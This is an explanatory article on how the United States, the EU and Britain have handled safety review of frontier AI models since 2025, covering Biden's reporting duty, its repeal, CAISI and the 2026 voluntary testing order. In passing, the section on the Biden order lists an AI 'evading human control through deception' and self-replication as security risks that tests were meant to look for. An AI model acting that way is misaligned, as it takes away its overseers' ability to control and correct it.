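# AI regulation in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom since 2025, and the retreat from safety review before release

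## What review before release means, and where the three governments stood in early 2025

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, executive orders, technical standards and voluntary agreements that influence how companies build and sell AI systems. Much of this regulation covers particular uses, such as hiring or medicine. A smaller part covers the underlying models, especially frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Since January 2025, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have diverged on whether anyone outside the developer must check a frontier model before the public can use it. Pre-release review means any check before release by someone outside the developer, whether the law requires it or the developer agrees to it. Its strongest form is pre-market approval, in which the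 law bars a product from sale until an authority approves it.

No US federal law has ever required approval of a general AI model before release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, found that Congress had enacted no law creating broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. In December 2026 approval was still only a proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would create a licensing regime for advanced models. The US government removed a duty to report, which is much weaker than a requirement to obtain approval. Saying that it removed "pre-market safety review" is therefore misleading if it implies that developers once needed approval.

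### Five levels of review

The scale below shows how reporting differs from approval. It runs from no outside involvement to full control over sale.

| Level | What happens before release | Example from another industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer tests its own product and decides alone | A software company tests a spreadsheet program in-house and ships it |
| 2 | The developer must report its results to government | American chemical makers must tell the environmental regulator when they learn that a substance poses a substantial risk |
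| 3 | Government tests the product by agreement with the developer | Developers of genetically modified crops bring safety data to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a voluntary consultation |
| 4 | The law sets duties and a regulator can step in | Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall |
| 5 | Nothing goes on sale without approval | Makers of the riskiest medical devices must win FDA approval first |

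The crop example is a loose fit, since the FDA examines the company's data and does not run the tests itself.

A single regulator can apply several levels of oversight, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medical devices (Congressional Research Service, 2026). All devices are subject to general controls, including registration and adverse event reporting. Moderate-risk devices (Class II) generally also need a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the maker argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The highest-risk devices (Class III) need premarket approval backed by clinical evidence. The FDA has most often put AI-enabled devices in Class II. Some AI products in the United States therefore face a government check before sale, but the general-purpose model behind a chatbot does not.

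The scale ranks legal force, not how closely anyone examines a model. A skilled government laboratory with voluntary early access to a model may learn more than a regulator with strong powers who only reads the developer's paperwork. However, the developer can set the terms of voluntary testing or stop cooperating. Developers cannot opt out of mandatory reporting, but officials may have no power to act on what they read.

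In a European conformity assessment, the provider or an independent body certifies before sale that a product meets legal requirements. The procedure resembles the American one for cars when the provider certifies its own product, and is close to approval when an independent body has to certify it.

### What the checking consists of

Outside reviewers of a frontier model mostly rely on two methods. One is model evaluation, in which they give the model a fixed set of tasks and score the results. The tasks might test whether the model can find and exploit a software flaw, or how much it helps a novice with the steps towards a biological weapon. Reviewers can then run the same tasks on the next model and compare the scores.

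Red-teaming is more open-ended. American officials used the definition in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023): "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Usually a dedicated team acts as an adversary. It tries to elicit harmful or discriminatory answers, looks for unforeseen behaviour, and changes its approach as it learns. Red-teaming is good at finding unexpected problems, but its results are hard to compare because they depend on who the testers are and how long they have.

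Both methods can show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as writing a working cyberattack, but not that it lacks one, because testers who fail might have succeeded with more time or access. It therefore matters how many days testers have, whether they can try the model with its safeguards switched off, and whether they finish before the company commits to a launch date. The order counted a model as potentially dangerous even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse. Safety assurance, the evidence and procedures that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its use, depends heavily on these testing conditions.

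### Training compute, and which models the rules cover

Nobody proposes to examine every model, so a law needs some way of picking out the few that matter. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single calculation on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. For the language models in common use a simple approximation works well:

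training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four.

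Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's threshold for the most capable models is 10²⁵, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Above it, the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, presumes that a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model, meaning one capable enough to carry extra safety duties. The former American threshold, in Biden's order, was 10²⁶. The model in the example would therefore have come under the stricter European duties but fallen short of the American reporting threshold by a factor of almost three. To reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters, its developer would have had to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

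The EU also has a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, above which a model that can generate text, audio, images or video generally counts as general-purpose. The European Commission (2025) devoted an annex of its guidelines to counting compute, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports some of the worked examples. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission puts its compute at 7.5 × 10²² operations, which matches the formula's result and is just under the threshold. Another model used 370,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips and came to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. This implies that the chips ran at about half their rated peak speed for the arithmetic common in training. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware in this way when the token count is unknown.

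Legislators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, without any argument about what the model will be able to do. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active ones. But compute is an imperfect guide to danger, partly because a better training method gets more capability from the same number of operations. Biden's order made some allowance for this weakness by setting the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its successor of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, does not use compute. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that would decide, from a model's cyber capabilities, whether it counts as a "covered frontier model", a term the order itself leaves undefined.

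### Where each government started

Of the three governments, only the EU had a comprehensive statute. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models followed in August. Duties for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive areas or built into regulated products, were due later.

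Britain decided in 2023 to rely on its existing regulators. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace this "pro-innovation" policy back to the years after Brexit. A 2022 policy paper stated the principle as regulating "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". A financial regulator would deal with AI in banking and a communications regulator with AI online. The government had conceded in 2021 that the sectors might end up with inconsistent or overlapping rules. The policy also left nobody legally responsible for a general-purpose model before someone put it to a particular use. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to fill that gap with legislation but had not done so by the time Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

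In the United States, presidents had set most AI policy by executive order. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had enacted fewer than 30 of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI introduced between 2017 and May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence legislation. An executive order directs federal agencies to use powers they already have, and it lasts only until a president revokes it. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order, which had included a duty to report safety tests.

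The three governments' positions on the five-level scale do not match their reputations. The United States had just given up mandatory reporting, but its standards agency had agreements with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Safety Institute, soon to become the AI Security Institute (AISI), also tested models with developers' consent. The EU had the strongest law, but the part covering such models would not apply for another six months. As far as public documents show, any government testing of frontier models in February 2025 depended on the companies' agreement.

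### The Paris summit

That month the differences became a public dispute. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in a series that began with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The change from "Safety" to "Action" in the name was deliberate. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a turn from safety towards adoption and investment, with France announcing more than €109 billion in commitments.

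The closing declaration called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Press counts of the signatories vary slightly, but the text published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, including China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

Britain's reasons for not signing differed from those of the United States. A government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed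 with.

The Law Gazette noted that the American government gave no official reason. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The closest it came to a public explanation was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. In the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance said he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also argued that restricting AI now would favour incumbents, and said that smaller firms already faced endless compliance costs under Europe's data protection law, which led some to block European users.

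The declaration commends the earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there, but it does not require any developer to show a model to anybody. Signing it would not have changed either government's testing arrangements, so the two missing signatures are not evidence of opposition to pre-release review.

### "Innovation-first" and "safety-first"

The Paris summit nonetheless established a common way of describing the three governments. The Associated Press (2025) contrasted a hands-off United States seeking to fuel innovation with a Europe tightening its rules for safety. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Digital regulation* briefing describes the US federal approach as a "minimalist, innovation-first agenda" and places the EU at the other end of the spectrum, with Britain in between. Advocates use the contrast too. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*,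 from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised the speech as a rejection of European precaution. "Safety-first" is the natural European counterpart to "innovation-first", even when writers don't use that exact term.

The two labels poorly describe what the governments say they want, because all three claim both aims. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes both aims in its title, and its opening lines reject "overly burdensome regulation". In Paris, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke mainly about European opportunity and a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Britain called its policy pro-innovation and also set up a safety institute.

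The labels also imply that more of one aim means less of the other, which is disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of broad federal rules expect regulation to help innovation by reducing legal uncertainty and raising public trust. President Macron argued similarly in Paris that AI needed rules to move forward. Opponents of broad federal rules answer that companies already regulate themselves and that new burdens would fall hardest on start-ups. A third group calls the choice a false dichotomy and prefers targeted rules that vary with the technology and its use.

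These labels go out of date quickly. The EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes a shift towards pragmatic adjustment on both sides of the Atlantic and warns that Europe's longer timelines may leave citizens less protected in the meantime. Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name within days of the summit and still tests models without a statutory basis.

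The United States has moved furthest from its label. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June 2026 order as a voluntary scheme that stops short of licensing and gives the government 30 days to examine new models before other trusted partners receive them. It also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Hashim and colleagues go further, arguing that the MONITOR Act's licensing regime would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

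## The American duty to report safety tests, and its repeal in January 2025

The reporting duty that President Trump ended in January 2025 fits on about one page of the Federal Register. It was in Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the part of the order that put duties on the companies building the most capable models. The full order was much longer and also dealt with civil rights and government purchasing. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted more than 100 requirements for federal agencies in it.

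### What section 4.2 required

Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could secure industrial supplies for defence. Section 705 lets the president demand reports from anyone where this is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to start using that power within 90 days.

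The duty covered companies that were developing, or showed they intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register (2023) defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. Such tasks include helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The order's compute thresholds (10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data) determined which models counted until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

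Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The rule covered clusters in a single data centre, connected by fast networking, with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or about 23 days at half speed. The government would have known who had equipment that could train a reportable model in under a month.

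Model developers had to report on:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they guarded them against theft
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on red-teaming, the third item had to include any tests the company had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not expressly require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report.

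Section 4.2 set no standard that AI systems had to pass and gave the government no power to delay or block a release, but officials made the duty sound stronger. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview published by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies needed to meet that bar. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her department would review companies' safety data but, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, did not say what it might do about what it found.

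### One survey and an unfinished rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. By October, companies had reported red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department did not name the companies or say how many had reported.

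In September 2024 the bureau proposed to replace the one-off survey with quarterly reporting. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the bureau each quarter about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and a further seven days for any follow-up. The questions would have to cover the subjects in Biden's order but could go beyond them. Models trained on biological data would get a separate survey.

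None of these deadlines depended on the model's planned release date. A developer could have listed a training run on 15 April, answered questions in May, finished red-teaming in June and released the model before its next notification on 15 July. The bureau might then have seen the final test results only after the release.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the compute threshold for models "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It put the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, or roughly two and a half full-time jobs.

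The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was open for comment until 11 October 2024, and no final rule followed. An online tracker still listed it only as a proposal in early 2026, and there is no sign of a formal withdrawal.

### What the repeal ended and what it left

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Congressional Research Service). The revocation immediately halted the reporting requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025).

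Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

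The administration gave its reasons in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). It describes Biden's requirements as "unnecessarily burdensome" and a threat to American technological leadership, and calls for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Neither the fact sheet nor the new order estimates the cost of the reporting duty or argues that it was unlawful.

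| Instrument | What it rested on | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report training, weight security and red-team results | Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Ended in January 2025 |
| Duty to report large computing clusters | The same | Ended in January 2025 |
| Quarterly reporting rule | The same | Never became final |
| Testing agreements of August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies' consent | Survived |
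| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | An act of Congress | Survived as voluntary guidance |
| US AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department's existing powers | Became CAISI in June 2025 |

The testing agreements could survive the repeal because they had never depended on the reporting duty. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside NIST, signed them in August 2024. By late October it had completed pre-release tests of one new model. These voluntary tests were the closest examination the government made of any frontier model in this period.

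The risk framework, a guide to managing the risks of AI systems, also had a separate origin, because Congress had assigned it to NIST (House Science Committee, 2026). Prabhakar and colleagues found that NIST was still maintaining it in August 2026.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute's standards had been voluntary, and the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points out that CAISI cannot issue regulations either.

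Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

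The list of tasks supports both readings. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for national security risks. But it was to focus on "demonstrable risks", and the statement's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They do not include self-replication, one of the four subjects in Biden's order. CAISI also gained jobs that have little to do with safety, such as assessing international competition in AI and opposing foreign regulation that burdens American companies.

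AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text of the action plan released in July 2025. The plan asked CAISI to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods, and to help gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects. It also asked CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Finally, it called for a research programme with the Pentagon's research agency on interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and control, which covered some of the concerns missing from Lutnick's examples.

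Most importantly for pre-release review, the plan called for CAISI to work with frontier developers to evaluate their models' national security risks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) welcomed the plan's attention to weapons risks. But the plan gave CAISI no power to require access to a model, so CAISI still depended on agreements with developers. It signed new ones in 2026.

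The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the risk framework. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

### The arguments for and against repeal

The most detailed legal case against the duty is *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Mehra argues that section 705 allows the president to collect information only for the Act's own purposes, chiefly ensuring the supply of critical goods for national defence. Past presidents had used the Act for things like minerals, ventilators and vaccines. AI was not in short supply, and Biden's order covered discrimination and job losses as well as security. Mehra also thinks courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs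 clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, also objected to using an emergency statute in peacetime.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had defended the duty before the election in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). He argues that Congress had widened the Act's definition of national defence to include critical infrastructure and homeland security. Presidents of both parties had used the Act well outside weapons production, for instance to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. Bullock concedes that officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys and that continuous reporting was new, but he finds nothing in the Act that forbids it.

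Bullock's argument is stronger on the reporting duty itself. Much of Mehra's evidence comes from the order's general statements of purpose, but section 4.2 refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. The proposed rule also explains at length why the armed forces would need reliable models. No court settled the question before the repeal. Mehra's brief suggests a milder remedy than repeal, in which Trump could lawfully rewrite the order to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities that foreign adversaries might exploit.

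There is little evidence that the duty was a heavy burden. Mehra warns of compliance costs and delayed products but acknowledges that dollar figures were not readily available. The bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours leaves out any cost of delay, but it would have to be many times too low to matter to companies of this size. Bullock reports that the developers that commented on the rule accepted mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for two reports a year instead of four and more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of compute thresholds to decide which companies had to report.

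A more persuasive worry was that the reports might lead to further regulation. The action plan criticised Biden's order because it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a complaint more about later rules than about the reports. Bullock, on the opposite side, also called the proposal a first step in regulating frontier models, because it would teach officials what to ask and how to interpret the answers.

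The free-speech objection fits section 4.2 poorly. None of the four testing topics concerned political opinions. The order's definition of red-teaming included searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so some reports might have covered what models say, but the section did not require companies to change a model's answers.

### How much assurance the duty had provided

The duty had given the public almost no direct assurance that a model was safe. The Defense Production Act keeps such reports confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. The Commerce Department has not published its findings or described any action it took on them. Companies reported the results of their own tests, and officials had no common standard for comparing developers. Since hardly any model then in use exceeded the compute threshold, the repeal mostly removed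 scrutiny of models that developers had yet to build.

For those later models, though, the duty had advantages over the testing agreements. It applied to every American company above the threshold, including any that would have refused to cooperate, while the agreements covered two developers. The government could choose the questions, and Bullock notes that the proposed rule carried possible civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply. The rule would also have given officials up to six months' notice of a large training run, so they could ask beforehand how the developer planned to test the model and protect its weights.

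## The voluntary pre-release review the United States set up in 2026

Fifteen months after President Trump ended the reporting duty, his administration began to build its own pre-release review, prompted by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could autonomously exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications. The company withheld it from the public but shared it with about 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their software, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power.

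By early May the administration was reconsidering safety tests it had once dismissed. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, had met technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos. The office was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI models used by federal, state and local governments. Testing would have been a condition of selling to government, but developers could still have released untested models to everyone else.

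The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, moved first. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the administration's priorities. With Anthropic and OpenAI, that made five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the terms in outline:

- CAISI can evaluate models before release and assess them again afterwards.
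- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what the underlying model can do.
- Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified facilities.

The announcement does not specify how many days CAISI has access to a model, or whether a developer must wait for the results before launching it. Like the 2024 agreements, the new ones depend on the developers' consent.

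### The May draft and the cancelled signing

Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order. On 8 May, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) said that the draft would not require government permission to release a model. The White House showed a version to companies on 19 May and invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on the afternoon of 21 May.

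The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had telephoned the president that morning without telling other officials. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, relaying Politico, puts the conversation on the previous evening. In both accounts, his main arguments were that reviews could slow American companies and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. He also reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating.

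SiliconANGLE (2026), again citing Politico, reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the order, while OpenAI supported it. Other reports said the problem was that several chief executives could not attend. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

The leaked draft, which Gizmodo published in full, told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" give the government access. It contained no penalty for staying out, and it stated that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some outlets wrongly described the draft as mandatory. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* warned that developers "could be forced" to hand over models. In June, The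 Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* contrasted the signed order with the "90-day mandatory testing" it attributed to the earlier draft. SiliconANGLE also reported that developers would submit models "at least" 90 days before release, but the draft allowed "up to" 90 days.

The scheme Trump declined to sign in May 2026 was therefore voluntary. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, cited people familiar with the draft who said it also postponed deciding what to do if reviewers found a model dangerous.

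### What changed before Trump signed

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later, on 2 June, without a ceremony. Most of it is identical to the leaked draft.

| Provision | Leaked draft, May 2026 | Signed order, 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), with a classified benchmark | The same |
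| Commerce Department's part | Consulted through the director of NIST | The Commerce Secretary joins the list, acting through the director of NIST |
| Licensing or preclearance | Section 3 authorises none | The same wording |
| Time to design the framework | 60 days | 60 days |
| Action if a model proves dangerous | No provision | No provision |

The shorter window addressed the complaint about delay but not Sacks's other worry, that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement, since the disclaimer against licensing was already in the draft. Either that worry mattered less to Trump than the delay, or others in the White House persuaded him to accept the risk. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the administration as divided, with a group reportedly including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanting the order signed.

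### How the order works, step by step

Section 3 of the White House order sets out a sequence that a developer can choose to follow:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Agencies assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.
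3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access leaks or steals the model) apply to that access.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
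5. The developer releases the model publicly. The order sets no date or condition for this.

Accounts differ on which release the 30 days come before. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) and many other news reports say public release. The order's wording is "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service both read the order as meaning release to trusted partners. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner.

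If a developer gives the government access on 1 September, trusted partners on 1 October and the public on 15 October, the government's 30 days end when the partners' access begins, but officials first get access 44 days before the public does. The order sets no maximum length for the partner stage and no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could offer the government three days and still be taking part. It is also unclear when the 30 days would start for a company that plans to skip the partner stage.

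Early access is mainly meant to help defenders. The order created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry would find and confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. It also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This extends Anthropic's approach with Mythos Preview, with officials now helping to choose the recipients.

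The order sets no passing score, requires no written verdict and gives nobody the power to postpone a launch, even if a model looks unsafe. It gives developers no way to appeal a designation and expressly creates no enforceable rights. The arrangement is at level 3, government testing by agreement, on the five-level scale from the start of this account.

The review also covers only a short period. Biden's unfinished reporting rule would have required developers to tell officials about a large training run up to six months ahead. Under Order 14409, the government may learn little about a model until its developer is nearly ready to share it with others.

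### The framework the White House kept private

The order left the practical rules to a framework due by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said agencies had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

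The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, the official said that just because the framework's details were unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would get the details.

What the public knows comes from people briefed at a White House meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the fullest account:

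- A covered model is closed-source (its developer does not publish the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Models under review stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several offices conduct the review together.
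- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they intend to release.

In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) interprets the limit on employees as applying to the developer's own staff. If that is right, the limit would be an unusual restraint on internal use, in which a company uses an unreleased model for its own projects. Axios's wording could also mean that the limit applies to government employees.

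Testers of a nearly finished model examine something close to what users will get, including its safeguards. But problems found at that stage are expensive to fix, and a company with a launch date has reason to prefer a quick patch to retraining.

The government has not published a list of participants. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the meeting. Nolan reports that Google also attended and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. A reported agreement is weaker evidence than a signature, particularly as Forlini could not tell whether the text was final.

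In June the administration was pressing Meta to submit models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which cited the New York Times. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, called Meta the lone holdout among major American developers. Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Meta's presence in August suggests that it had agreed by then, though neither side appears to have published a signed agreement.

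Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The organisations argued that secrecy helped the largest developers, because the briefings had mostly left out smaller and open-source companies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). There is no sign that the White House had released it by early December. The Accord that companies signed with Trump in September is a separate set of pledges.

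Allied governments have the same problem as small companies. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not reply.

### CAISI's capacity

Frazier and Rozenshtein question whether CAISI has the resources to review every model that might be waiting. They cite Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. Under the draft's 90-day window, all six could have been under review at once. At the same rate, a 30-day window would leave about two under review at any time. Trump's cut to 30 days therefore shortened the queue, but it also left testers a third of the time for each model.

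By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. If the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024, that is about two a month, which matches Chilson's figure for releases. But the total may include quick checks and tests of models already on the market, so the match is less reassuring than it looks. The count shows that a small office can test many models, but it doesn't show how thoroughly they were tested.

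ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the office "tiny". Neither NIST's announcement of the agreements nor the June order gives its headcount or budget. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as the benchmark.

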